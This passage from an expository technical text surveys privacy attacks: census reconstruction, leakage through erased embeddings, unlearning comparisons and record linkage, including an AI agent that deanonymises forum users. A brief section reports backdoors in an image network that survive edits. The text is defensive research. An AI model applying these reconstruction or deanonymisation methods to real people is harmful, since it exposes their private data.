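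In these figures, "exact" means exact up to an age range, such as 30 to 34, for most adults. The attack rebuilds the file after swapping, not people's original answers. Compared with the original answers, 91.9% of the rebuilt records were right if ages only had to fall in the same range, and 46.6% were right if the exact age had to match.

### What the census attack showed

A rebuilt record has no name on it. To identify the person, an attacker must match the record by block, sex and age to a list that includes names. Critics have argued that the Bureau's result is much weaker evidence about this step than its headline numbers make it seem.

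One objection is that many reconstructions may fit the same tables. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) argued that there are practically infinitely many, and that each assigns different identities to the records. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) made the wider case in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*. The later uniqueness check rules out multiple reconstructions for the 97 million people in solved blocks, but not for everyone else or for exact ages.

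Even when several reconstructions fit the published totals, an attacker can be certain of the records they share. Without the count x₁ + x₃ = 2 in the first example about the four patients, two lists fit the remaining counts, (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1), and persons 3 and 4 are ill in both. Travis Dick, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues built on this idea in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2023). They ran a randomised reconstruction many times and ranked the resulting records by how often they came up, so that an attacker could act on the top records and ignore the doubtful ones. The ranking was reliable, and it beat guesses based on the population the data came from. Commercial laptops are enough to run the attack, according to FCW's *Census Bureau data susceptible to ‘reconstruction attacks’ exposing individual data, report claims* (2023).

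A second objection is that some correct matches can come from guessing. If nearly everyone in a block is white, anyone can guess a resident's race without rebuilding any records. Ruggles and Van Riper (2022), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, criticised the Bureau for not comparing its early results with what chance would produce. Francis (2022) noted in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* that only 57% of the census records are unique on the five facts, so matching a record does not always identify a person.

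Abowd and colleagues later made the comparison by linking the rebuilt records to two lists of names and addresses, one from commercial data of the time and one with the accurate block, sex and age of everyone on it. They then measured how often the race and ethnicity they attached to a person were correct. The guesses in the table are either the most common answer in the person's block or an answer drawn at random in proportion to how common it is there. "Exposed minority" means someone in an exactly solved block who differs from most of the block in race or ethnicity and is the only person there of their sex and age group.

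| People | Outside list | Attack correct | Most common answer | Proportional guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Commercial | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone | Accurate | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Exposed minority | Commercial | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Exposed minority | Accurate | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The critics were right about the national figures, since guessing the most common answer did better than the attack with commercial data. But for the exposed minority, 3.4 million people selected because their answer is uncommon, the attack beat the proportional guess by about 75 percentage points. The proportional guess is the fairer comparison here because guessing the most common answer is bound to fail for this group. With the accurate list, the attack found a match for 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million.

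The disagreement is partly about what should count as a leak. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents are white. A guess that a given resident is white will usually be right, but it would be just as reliable if that resident had never filled in the census. In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) therefore argue that an inference is a breach only if it depends on the person's own answers being in the data. A standard that forbade all confident guesses would also forbid useful statistics, because information about a population lets people make such guesses about its members.

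The same paper answers the point about unique records. Suppose a table shows that all ten men of a certain age and ethnicity in one postcode have cancer. None of them has a unique record, but the table still reveals each man's diagnosis.

Francis found that simple neighbourhood-level guessing also worked on data protected by the Bureau's newer system, which was used for the 2020 census and adds random noise under differential privacy. Francis also suspected that the Bureau's own attack would do about as well on such data as on the 2010 tables. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data, however, the attack, using the accurate list, was right about only 21.8% of the exposed minority it matched. This is close to a proportional guess, so the suspicion was wrong. More swapping was a poor substitute for the noise, since an attacker would still have been right 77.9% of the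 time after the Bureau had swapped half of all households.

The Bureau's evidence calls for some caution because outsiders can repeat the reconstruction from public files but cannot check it against the confidential answers, and all the researchers worked for the Bureau or its contractors at the time. The researchers chose race and ethnicity, which may seem like mild secrets, as an illustration. They point out that the census tables also cover same-sex marriages and adopted children, but they did not test whether an attack could recover those facts. On balance, the results are strong evidence that the 2010 tables exposed people who differ from their neighbours, but weak evidence of any extra risk to people who do not.

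### Coarser totals still add up

In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned random noise from the Census Bureau's publications. The order makes coarsening (rounding, grouping or using ranges) the preferred protection and allows the Bureau to withhold figures only as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, and that published tables may become less detailed, especially for small areas.

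Dwork (2026) argues in *An American privacy emergency* that coarsening can make statistics less useful and still fail to keep them confidential. Dwork's example is a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing the number of employees at either brewery would expose a single business, so the Bureau publishes the number of beer-industry employees in each town and the numbers of brewing and bottling employees in the whole county.

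Suppose these totals are 17 for North Bend, 28 for South Bend, 32 for brewing and 13 for bottling. The North Bend brewery could then have anywhere from 4 to 17 employees. Now suppose the Bureau also publishes a combined total of 20 for the two publicly owned businesses, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler. Subtracting the South Bend total from the brewing total and adding this new total gives 32 − 28 + 20 = 24, which is twice the number of employees at the North Bend brewery because the other businesses cancel out. The brewery therefore has 12 employees, and the other three numbers follow from the totals.

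Each of the five figures combines data from two businesses, so a rule against publishing figures about a single business would allow all five. The Bureau could protect the businesses' records by publishing few enough totals, but it would have to check all the totals together, and each new table would add more to check.

### Synthetic records and the people behind them

Another approach is to publish invented records that have the same statistical patterns as the real ones. In *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) compare attacks on such releases, testing 14 attacks on 13 ways of protecting a table across five datasets. The team had won a 2025 challenge, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to recover hidden facts from protected data.

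The attacker knows a few facts about a person, such as age, sex and education, and wants to infer the rest. Most of the attacks train a classifier on the published records to predict the hidden facts from the known ones, then apply it to that person. Anyone who trains a probe on erased embeddings does much the same.

The choice of attack made little difference compared with the method of protection. On Adult, a standard collection of US census records, a random forest (an ordinary classifier that combines many decision trees) averaged 26.5 points out of 100, and the best attack, which the team had designed, averaged 28.2. Correct guesses of rare values count for more in this score, and always guessing the most common value scored about 10.5. The same random forest scored 16.0 against the strictest setting of a differentially private generator called MST, but 52.3 against a method that deletes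 unusual records and publishes the others unchanged.

As in the census dispute, an attack can score high either because the release reveals information about particular people or because it describes the population well. To tell these apart, Golob and colleagues ran the attack on people whose records were used to produce the release and on similar people whose records were not. The table gives the scores for predicting whether somebody has a high income, where guessing would score 50.

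| Method of protection | People in the data | People not in the data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting unusual records | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| Swapping values between records | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| TabDDPM (a diffusion model) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop (predicts one column at a time) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST at a very weak privacy setting | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |

TabDDPM and Synthpop look equally risky for people outside the data, but TabDDPM is much riskier for people in it, even though every record it publishes is invented. The extra risk falls mainly on people with unusual combinations of characteristics. None of the differentially private generators had a difference in risk between people inside and outside the data that was distinguishable from zero.

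The researchers also tested whether they could predict how much an attacker would recover by measuring how closely a release matches the real data. None of the measures they tried was reliable, so they had to attack a release to find out how much it revealed. Two releases scored almost equally well on one measure, but attackers reconstructed one of them one and a half times as accurately as the other.

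### What carries over to erased representations

The Dinur–Nissim theorem does not show that an attacker can recover an erased concept from every edited representation. The attack works because each published number is a sum of people's secrets over a known group, whereas a network computes each coordinate of an embedding from one person's input. If the edited embeddings are independent of the concept, for example because the edit set every coordinate to zero, they contain no information about it that an attacker could recover.

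A set of numbers can be unsafe even when each one is safe by itself, and that lesson does carry over to concept erasure. Linear guardedness covers weighted sums of coordinates as well as single coordinates, but not products like the one in the three-coordinate example.

In one respect, someone with erased embeddings has an easier task than the census attacker, who had to rebuild the individual records first. An erased file already has one row per person, and for a concept with two values, LEACE changes each row along only one direction. The nearest census equivalent would be publishing everyone's individual record without the race column, after adjusting the other columns so that none of them correlated with race. The Bureau did not release individual records that detailed in 2010.

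A probe that successfully detects chest tubes from released embeddings also counts as a breach under the census researchers' test, because it discloses something about a particular patient. The probe may learn from other patients what chest tubes look like, which is knowledge about a population, but the attacker needs a particular patient's row to apply that knowledge to them. Without the row, the attacker could make no prediction, or at best could guess from the overall rate.

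Erasure can itself help a reader reconstruct who has the concept. Suppose a file has three people and one coordinate, with the values 0, 1 and −1 after the edit. A reader knows that the engineer fitted the eraser on this file, so people with and without the concept have exactly the same average. The only way to split the three people into two groups with equal averages is to put the person with the value 0 in one group and the other two people in the other. A reader who also knows whether one of the three has the concept can then work out whether the other two do.

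In a larger file, every coordinate gives an equation of this kind about the secret labels. If there are fewer people than coordinates, the equations generally have only one solution that divides people into two groups, and ordinary linear algebra can find it. With 768 coordinates and many thousands of people, there are far fewer equations than the efficient Dinur–Nissim attack needs. An engineer with a small file can avoid the problem by fitting the eraser on other people's data. The averages in the file will then differ slightly, and each equation will typically be off by an amount on the order of √n, which is about the level of noise at which the efficient attack stops working. However, the eraser will then leak a little information to linear probes, as any eraser does on new data.

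## Checking what several outputs reveal together

The census attack combined totals that each looked harmless alone. The closest counterpart for an erased concept is to combine several linear readings of an edited embedding, none of which reveals the concept by itself. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows when this can succeed.

Someone might erase gender from a set of embeddings and then train a second classifier on them for another task, such as predicting people's professions. Outsiders see only the labels it assigns. *Null It Out* and other earlier papers assumed that these labels could not reveal gender, because no linear classifier could predict it from the embeddings. Whether that is true depends largely on how many different labels the second classifier can assign.

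### Classifiers with two labels

To measure the leak, Ravfogel and colleagues use a version of mutual information for readers of limited ability, which Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020. Take a class V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Let H_V(Z) be the lowest average cross-entropy, in bits, that any of them can reach without looking at the representation, and H_V(Z|X) the lowest that any of them can reach by using it. The difference is the predictive information:

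I_V(X→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, the predictive information equals the mutual information. If V contains only logistic regressions and the concept has two values, the predictive information is zero exactly when the representation linearly guards the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues allow for a small leak by calling a representation log-linearly guarded if its predictive information is below some chosen ε.

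They prove that a classifier with two labels cannot make such a leak worse. If the embeddings contain less than ε of predictive information about a two-valued concept, so do the labels. The proof covers predictors that round every probability to one of two values, say 90% and 10%. The classifier assigns "yes" on one side of a flat boundary and "no" on the other. Someone who sees only the label can predict a probability of 90% for "yes" and 10% for "no", the reverse, or the same probability for both. Each of these strategies is also a rounded linear predictor on the embeddings, so the guarantee already limits how well it can do.

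The loss of a rounded predictor depends only on how often it is right, so the theorem needs embeddings on which no linear classifier is noticeably more accurate than the majority guess. LEACE does not guarantee that. In the three-coordinate example, a two-label classifier could answer "yes" whenever the remaining coordinates, s and zs, add up to more than 1, which would give it 75% accuracy. z would always be +1 after a "yes", but only a third of the time after a "no". By this calculation, the labels reveal 0.31 bits about z, even though a logistic regression can extract nothing about z from the edited points.

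Suppose the accuracy condition does hold, with men and women equally common and no linear classifier predicting gender more than 2 percentage points better than chance. Another result in the paper then implies that, for any two-label linear classifier, the proportions of women and men who get a "yes" differ by at most 4 points, however unevenly men and women are spread across the professions.

### Classifiers with four labels

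A classifier with more than two labels usually computes one weighted sum per label and picks the label with the highest sum. Linear guardedness applies to each sum, but not to the choice between them.

In the three-coordinate example, the two surviving coordinates, s and zs, put the four possible points in a plane, each in its own quadrant. The classifier below has one label for each quadrant.

| (s, zs) | A: s + zs | B: −s + zs | C: −s − zs | D: s − zs | Label | z |
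|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | A | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | C | +1 |
| (+1, −1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | D | −1 |
| (−1, +1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | B | −1 |

Each of the four scores averages zero both when z = +1 and when z = −1, as the theorem behind LEACE requires. But labels A and C occur only when z = +1, and labels B and D only when z = −1. Anyone who knows this can determine z from the label.

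Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose flat boundaries can divide the embedding space into regions so that everyone in a region has the same value of the concept. Then some classifier with one label per region reveals practically the whole concept, even if the embeddings are log-linearly guarded.

That condition is easier to meet than it sounds, at least for a fixed file, because with enough boundaries every person ends up in a region of their own. But a classifier built this way has only memorised the file and would be useless for predicting anything about new people. The danger comes from a small number of regions that also give correct labels for people the attacker has not seen. Only an experiment can show whether real embeddings have such regions.

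A language model's choice of token can also depend on a concept that someone erased from the layer before the model's last step, just as the letters in the table can. This undermines researchers' common argument that the last step can't recover the concept because it is linear. The argument is correct for the scores that the step computes, but the model then uses those scores to choose among thousands of possible tokens, and the argument doesn't cover that choice.

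### How much gender the labels revealed

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT embeddings of the biographies, after erasing gender with R-LACE. A linear classifier trained to predict gender from the edited embeddings was at most 2% better than guessing the majority gender. They then drew 15 random pairs of professions, trained an ordinary two-label classifier on each pair, and measured how well its labels predicted gender for biographies outside the training set. The labels revealed much less about gender than the unedited embeddings did, so R-LACE gave decent protection for ordinary use.

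Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the worst case by training the first classifier to choose the labels that best revealed gender, so the labels no longer stood for professions. With two labels, this adversarial classifier leaked more information about gender than the ordinary classifiers did, but less than the unedited embeddings. They attribute the leak to R-LACE, which did not generalise perfectly to new biographies.

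They then repeated the adversarial test with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 labels. Between 4 and 8 labels were enough to recover almost all the information about gender.

This is strong evidence that the gender information was still in the embeddings and easy to extract. The adversarial classifier and the classifier that takes its labels as input together form a neural network with only 4 to 8 hidden units. Anyone who trains such a pair counts as a nonlinear reader among the five attackers, even though each classifier is linear.

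The experiment with more than two labels is much weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers, because it used only adversarial ones. It leaves open how much a normal classifier for all 28 professions would reveal about gender. An accurate one must reveal something, because some professions have a much larger share of women than others. But its labels aren't arranged to expose gender, which was the adversarial classifier's only purpose. The adversarial figure matters when the person who designs the labels is also the person the erasure is meant to stop. For example, a hospital might let an outside team work with edited embeddings on the hospital's computers and take away only the labels. If the team chooses what the labels mean, it could use them to extract the erased concept.

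### Why processing can add predictive information

Under the data processing inequality, processing data cannot increase mutual information. If a program computes a label from an embedding and uses nothing else about the person, the label has at most as much mutual information with gender as the embedding has. However, processing can increase predictive information.

In the three-coordinate example, the edited point and the letter that names its quadrant each have one bit of mutual information with z, so naming the quadrant adds no information about z. But it raises the predictive information for logistic regressions from zero to one bit, because it does the one step that a logistic regression cannot do and leaves a linear problem.

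If a release has zero mutual information with a concept, so does anything computed from that release alone. Differential privacy has a similar property, but linear guardedness does not. Even zero mutual information does not protect a concept against someone who has two releases.

### Two safe releases can be unsafe together

Suppose a hospital computes s and zs for each patient, where z records whether the patient had a chest tube. It sends s to one team in January and zs to another in June. Each number is independent of z, so each release would pass even a test of zero mutual information. If the teams share their files, they can multiply the two numbers and learn z, one full bit, for every patient. This is a calculation on an invented example, not a measured leak, but it shows that checking each release separately does not establish that z is erased from the releases together.

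Linear guardedness has one advantage, which is that it still holds when files are combined. It requires each coordinate to have zero covariance with the concept, so if two edited files are both exactly guarded for the same people, the files placed side by side are guarded too, and a linear predictor does no better with both than with one.

The words "exactly" and "same people" are essential, though. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, a and b. The hospital fits its first eraser on a sample in which the class means differ in the direction (1, 0), and releases (0, b). Later it refits the eraser on a new sample, finds the direction (1, 0.1), and releases (0, b − 0.1a) for the same patients. A linear reader learns little from either file alone. But subtracting the later file's second coordinate from the earlier file's leaves 0.1a, and multiplying by ten recovers a, the coordinate the hospital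 meant to hide.

The same algebra applies to embeddings with 768 coordinates. For a concept with two values, each eraser collapses one direction. Unless both erasers collapse the same direction, the two files together determine the original embedding. Rounding in the stored numbers makes recovery less precise when the directions are very close, but a hospital should not rely on that. It can avoid the problem by applying one fixed eraser to every release of the same patients' embeddings.

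Releasing several layers of a network raises the same problem if they come from an ordinary run and each was edited separately. One layer could hold s while another holds zs. Concept scrubbing is different because the model computes each layer from the edited version of the one before. A reader with unlimited computing power could therefore learn nothing from the later layers that they couldn't learn from the first edited layer's values at every position in the text. But this helps only if the first edited layer has no information about the concept, and linear erasure does not ensure that.

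A test at one layer is also weak evidence about the next. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) edited a small image network to forget the digit 3 by removing the directions in which pictures of a 3 differed most from the others. A linear probe could explain 1.4% of the variation between forgotten and kept pictures at the edited layer, but 46% one layer later.

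The layers before an edit can also keep what the edit hides. The same researchers planted three kinds of backdoor in a larger image network. A backdoor is a hidden pattern that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the pattern appears in a picture. After the researchers edited one layer, the backdoors worked only 1.5% to 7.8% of the time. For edits at the last layer, they also tested the features just before the edit, which still carried the three backdoors at rates of 94%, 100% and 73%. A clean network scored 1.5%, 58% and 2.4% on the same test, so the evidence is strong for the first and third kinds and weaker for the second.

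### Comparing a model before and after unlearning

Unlearning can leave two versions of a model in circulation, because some people may still have the old one. Comparing them can reveal something about what was deleted, even if the deletion was perfect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built models from which they could delete records with little computation and get the same model that retraining would give, up to rounding error. This held for all 2,400 deletion requests they tried. In a separate test with small models of the same kind, they measured how well an attacker could tell which records had been deleted. An attacker with only the new model did no better than chance, but one who also had the old model reached an AUROC of 0.953 when 250 records were deleted together and 0.9998 when only one was. The researchers deliberately overfit these models so that there would be something to leak,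 so the results show that such leakage is possible but not how much is typical.

The strict definition of unlearning in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) requires that nobody can tell the unlearned model from one retrained without the data, even with access to the original model. Four published methods failed this test on an image classifier. Retraining passes by definition, but comparing the retrained model with the original can still reveal whose data the developer removed. Passing the test therefore shows that the deletion worked, but others may still be able to detect it.

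People who never asked for deletion are also at risk. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed 5% of the training data from image classifiers by full retraining, then tried to tell which other pictures the models had been trained on. The attacker could only query the models and see the output probabilities. The table compares the attack's accuracy using one model with its accuracy using both the original and the retrained model. Guessing would score 0.5.

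| Pictures and network | Old model only | New model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 0.822 | 0.833 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| SVHN, ALLCNN | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.822 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.821 |

The second model helps because retraining barely changes a network's confidence on pictures it has memorised, while its confidence on unfamiliar pictures changes more. Training with differential privacy reduced the attack to near chance but lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 33 to 43 points. Xue and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and the attack was less accurate against approximate unlearning methods, which need less computation.

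Those attacks concern individual records. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied whole concepts in models that generate images and video. The attacker has the public weights of the original model, the weights of the edited one, and a vocabulary of ordinary words, but does not know which concepts the provider erased or how many. Using the difference between the weights, the attack identified the exact set of erased objects 98% to 100% of the time on average, depending on the erasure method and image model. It needed no generated images and took seconds.

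Comparing outputs was much less effective than comparing weights. For models with five erased concepts, Deng and colleagues gave each attack the number of concepts to find. Comparing the weights from before and after erasure found all of the concepts, while comparing images generated by the two versions found between 16% and 52%, depending on the erasure method. A provider who tests only whether people can spot the change in the images would therefore greatly underestimate what an attacker can learn from the weights.

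The attack identifies what the provider erased but does not restore it. This can be harmful even when the original model is public. If a provider has removed the likenesses of a few people who asked for protection, an attacker can learn from the edit who they are, which the original model doesn't show. A similar comparison could presumably show which dangerous topics a developer chose to remove from a language model, although these experiments did not test that. They used everyday objects, at most 20 at a time, and the attack can only find concepts in its vocabulary.

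*TRACE* (2026) compares a language model before and after approximate unlearning and reconstructs the deleted text itself, without access to that text. In one example, it recovers a sentence from a report on an England cricket match word for word. The examples show that exact recovery can happen, but they were selected, so they cannot show how often.

Withholding the old model may not prevent all of this. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found that unlearning leaves detectable traces in a language model's answers and internal representations. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses ordinary queries to work out which prompts a developer targeted, even when the model no longer gives the forgotten answers. The attack depends on the model behaving differently around the forgotten item, so it may fail against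 a method that leaves no such difference.

### Testing releases together

An engineer checking for these leaks should start by listing everything one reader could plausibly obtain about the same person or from the same model. That includes files sent to different teams if the teams might share them.

If the reader gets a single label per person, the engineer can count how many people with and without the concept receive each label. That table shows everything the label reveals by itself, so the engineer doesn't need a probe. With several outputs, the table soon becomes too large. Ten outputs with four labels each have more than a million combinations, so the engineer has to train a probe on all ten at once and score it on new people. Comparing its score with the best score from any single output shows how much the combination adds. The probe should be nonlinear so that it can detect products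 such as s × zs.

For an edit inside a model, the test should cover every layer, including those before the edit, and then several layers joined together. A model that never saw the digit 3 may still separate pictures of a 3 from other digits because it has learned what the others look like, so chance is not always the right score to aim for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore compare each layer with the same layer in several models retrained without the forgotten data. This retraining is practical for small networks but takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

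The claim should also say who has earlier versions (unedited embeddings, files from a different eraser, or the weights from before unlearning). If people could only query an old model, the provider can retire it, but anyone who saved its answers can still compare them with the new model's. Some users may have a good reason to want both versions, since comparing them is one way to confirm a deletion, but the provider could let an independent auditor do this instead. If the old weights are already public, the provider can't prevent the comparison and should assume attackers can find out what it tried to remove.

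## Checking what side information adds

Even a hospital that records everything it has released about its patients can't account for everything readers already know about them. In the 1990s, privacy researchers showed that someone could use an ordinary voter list to identify patients in medical records without names.

### Linking records to outside data

The Group Insurance Commission bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees. It collected nearly a hundred facts about each medical visit by about 135,000 employees and family members. The Commission believed the data were anonymous without names, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The file still contained each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex.

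Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes buying the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars. The list gave voters' names and addresses along with their ZIP code, birth date and sex, three facts that also appeared in the medical records. William Weld, then the governor, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so the three facts identified his medical records. Sweeney had earlier estimated from 1990 census data that these facts were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans.

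*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) is more sceptical about the case. One reason for caution is that a voter list leaves out residents who never registered, so the only match on the list may not be the only match in the city, and the attacker has a strong guess but no proof.

Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. The data holder first decides which columns an outsider could also find elsewhere, which together are called the quasi-identifier. The data holder then makes the values in these columns less precise, for example by cutting a birth date to a year or dropping the last digit of a ZIP code, until every combination of values appears in at least k rows. Someone with a voter list can then match a person to no fewer than k rows.

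K-anonymity hides which row belongs to a person, but it may not hide sensitive information about them. In Sweeney's example of a table with k = 2, the two black women born in 1965 in one area both have hypertension. Anyone who knows that such a woman is in the table learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. The method also relies on the data holder to guess correctly what outsiders know. Sweeney stated this assumption and aimed mainly to protect against known attacks, since nobody can consider every attack in advance.

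Netflix's film ratings show how hard that guess can be. In 2006 the company published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) worked out how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their method scores each record by how well its ratings and dates fit what the attacker knows, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It accepts the best match only if it scores well above the second best.

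Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the Netflix records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. An attacker could learn that much from a chat with a colleague or from public reviews. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film site, and found two users whose ratings fitted one Netflix record far better than any other. They could not confirm the matches, and the sample was too small to show how many people an attacker could identify this way.

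Data such as film ratings have no sensible quasi-identifier, because a rating of an obscure film may identify one subscriber and be what another wants to hide. Embeddings pose a similar problem, because none of the 768 coordinates is obviously the one an outsider could match.

k-anonymity can also fail when two organisations each apply it correctly. In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008), Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of Alice, whose employer knows that she is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and recently visited both hospitals in her city. The hospitals publish separate anonymised tables, and several rows in each fit what the employer knows.

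| Hospital | Rows that fit Alice | Conditions in those rows |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (twice) |
| Second | 6 | AIDS, tuberculosis (twice), flu, cancer (twice) |

If Alice visited both hospitals for the same condition, it must be AIDS, because nothing else appears in both lists.

Ganta and colleagues tested this attack on two collections of census records, with occupation as the secret. From each collection they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately with k = 5. Comparing the anonymised samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one collection and about 60% in the other. Two stricter versions of k-anonymity, which also control how varied the secrets in each group are, exposed fewer people, but still many. These figures assume that an attacker can always find the right group.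 With one method of grouping, a rule of thumb found it about 70% of the time.

Sweeney had already warned about publishing two tables from the same private data. She recommended basing the second table on the first, but two hospitals can't do that if they don't know about each other's releases.

Linkage has since become much cheaper, because language models can do it from ordinary text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the user. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who advertise their identity are probably easier to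 find than people who hide it. Even so, a hospital should not assume that outside facts about its patients are hard to collect.

### What a permitted label already reveals

For erased embeddings, the most useful side information is often another label. The hospital's outside teams are building a detector for collapsed lungs, so the hospital has to let them learn whether a patient has one. This diagnosis is the permitted label W, and the chest tube is the concept Z. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so someone who knows W can infer a good deal about Z without looking at an embedding.

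He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, and their counts show how closely the two labels are associated.

| | Chest tube | No chest tube | Share with a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1,253 | 1,943 | 39% |
| No collapsed lung | 170 | 15,871 | 1% |

Inferring the tube from the diagnosis is called imputation. Editing the embeddings can't prevent it if the reader knows the diagnosis, because it doesn't use the embeddings. Collapsed lungs appear in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without one, so the highest AUROC anyone can reach from the diagnosis alone is 0.886, which is one half plus half the difference between these shares. He and colleagues call this maximum the imputation ceiling.

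The biographies have the same problem. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) tests erasure on the biographies of surgeons and nurses, where guessing that every surgeon is a man and every nurse is a woman is right 88% of the time. Erasing gender but keeping profession cannot prevent that guess.

Conditional leakage is what the release reveals about Z beyond what W already reveals. To measure it, an engineer compares only patients with the same diagnosis. If two patients both have collapsed lungs, the diagnosis cannot help an attacker tell which of them has a tube, so any success must come from the embeddings. The census researchers similarly distinguished a guess based on the population from an inference that depends on a person's own answers.

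Conditional leakage can be total even if neither W nor the release reveals anything about Z by itself. In the earlier example, W and Z are coin flips and the release is their exclusive or (1 if they differ, 0 if they match), so a reader who knows W can always recover Z.

To detect such a leak, a probe must have W and the release at the same time. *Conditional probing* (2021) compares a probe that has only a baseline, here W, with one that has the baseline and the representation X together. In the notation for predictive information, the improvement is

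H_V(Z|W) − H_V(Z|W,X).

For the coin flips, this is one bit for any class of probes that can compute XOR. The more obvious test, which subtracts the score of a probe trained on W from the score of a probe trained on X, would give zero.

### Why no edit can satisfy both conditions

A hospital might want its embeddings to be linearly guarded both over all patients and among the patients with each diagnosis. He et al. prove that this is impossible if the diagnosis and the tube are associated and the embeddings still carry a linear signal for the diagnosis.

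The proof needs only one equation. Let q be the share of patients with W = 1. Among patients with W = w, let c_w be the covariance between the embedding and Z, μ_w the average embedding, and ρ_w the share who have Z = 1. Then

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

The first two terms come from differences among patients with the same diagnosis, and the last comes from differences between the two diagnoses. Linear guardedness over all patients makes the left side zero, and guardedness within each diagnosis makes c₀ and c₁ zero, so the last term must also be zero. Then either ρ₁ equals ρ₀, so W and Z are not associated, or μ₁ equals μ₀, so there is no difference between the diagnoses that a linear detector could use.

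Suppose a linear detector gives patients with a collapsed lung an average score of 1 and everyone else an average of 0, whether or not they have a tube. Patients with a tube then average 0.88 and patients without one average 0.11, because collapsed lungs are more common among patients with a tube. The conflict arises because guardedness over all patients requires these two averages to be equal.

One way to close the gap is to lower the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube now have a different average score from those without, so a reader who knows the diagnosis can use the score to help infer whether a patient has a tube. The detector also gets worse, because patients with a collapsed lung and a tube now average 0.23, close to the average of 0 for patients with neither.

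Removing nonlinear information as well would not resolve the conflict. He and colleagues prove that if W and Z are associated, a release that is fully independent of Z but still carries information about W must reveal something about Z to a reader who knows W. The theorem does not determine how much, so a particular leak could be too small to matter.

When W and Z are not associated, an edit can satisfy both conditions, but LEACE's edit may not. LEACE removes only one direction, and the embeddings may encode a tube in one direction for patients with collapsed lungs and in another for everyone else.

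### Two audits that missed the leak

For their main test on the X-rays, He and colleagues used embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. They used separate groups of patients to fit LEACE, train the attackers and test them.

The edited embeddings would have passed two common audits. One trains a linear probe on the data used to fit the eraser, and the probe scored exactly 0.5, as it must. The other compares how well an attacker can predict the diagnosis from the edited embeddings alone with how well it can be predicted from W alone. The attacker reached an AUROC of 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886 for W, so the embeddings seem to add nothing to what W reveals about the diagnosis.

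But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could tell which patients with the same diagnosis had tubes, with an AUROC of 0.771. To see how high a score could get by luck, He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis before training the attacker. This gave a threshold of 0.578, well below the real attacker's score.

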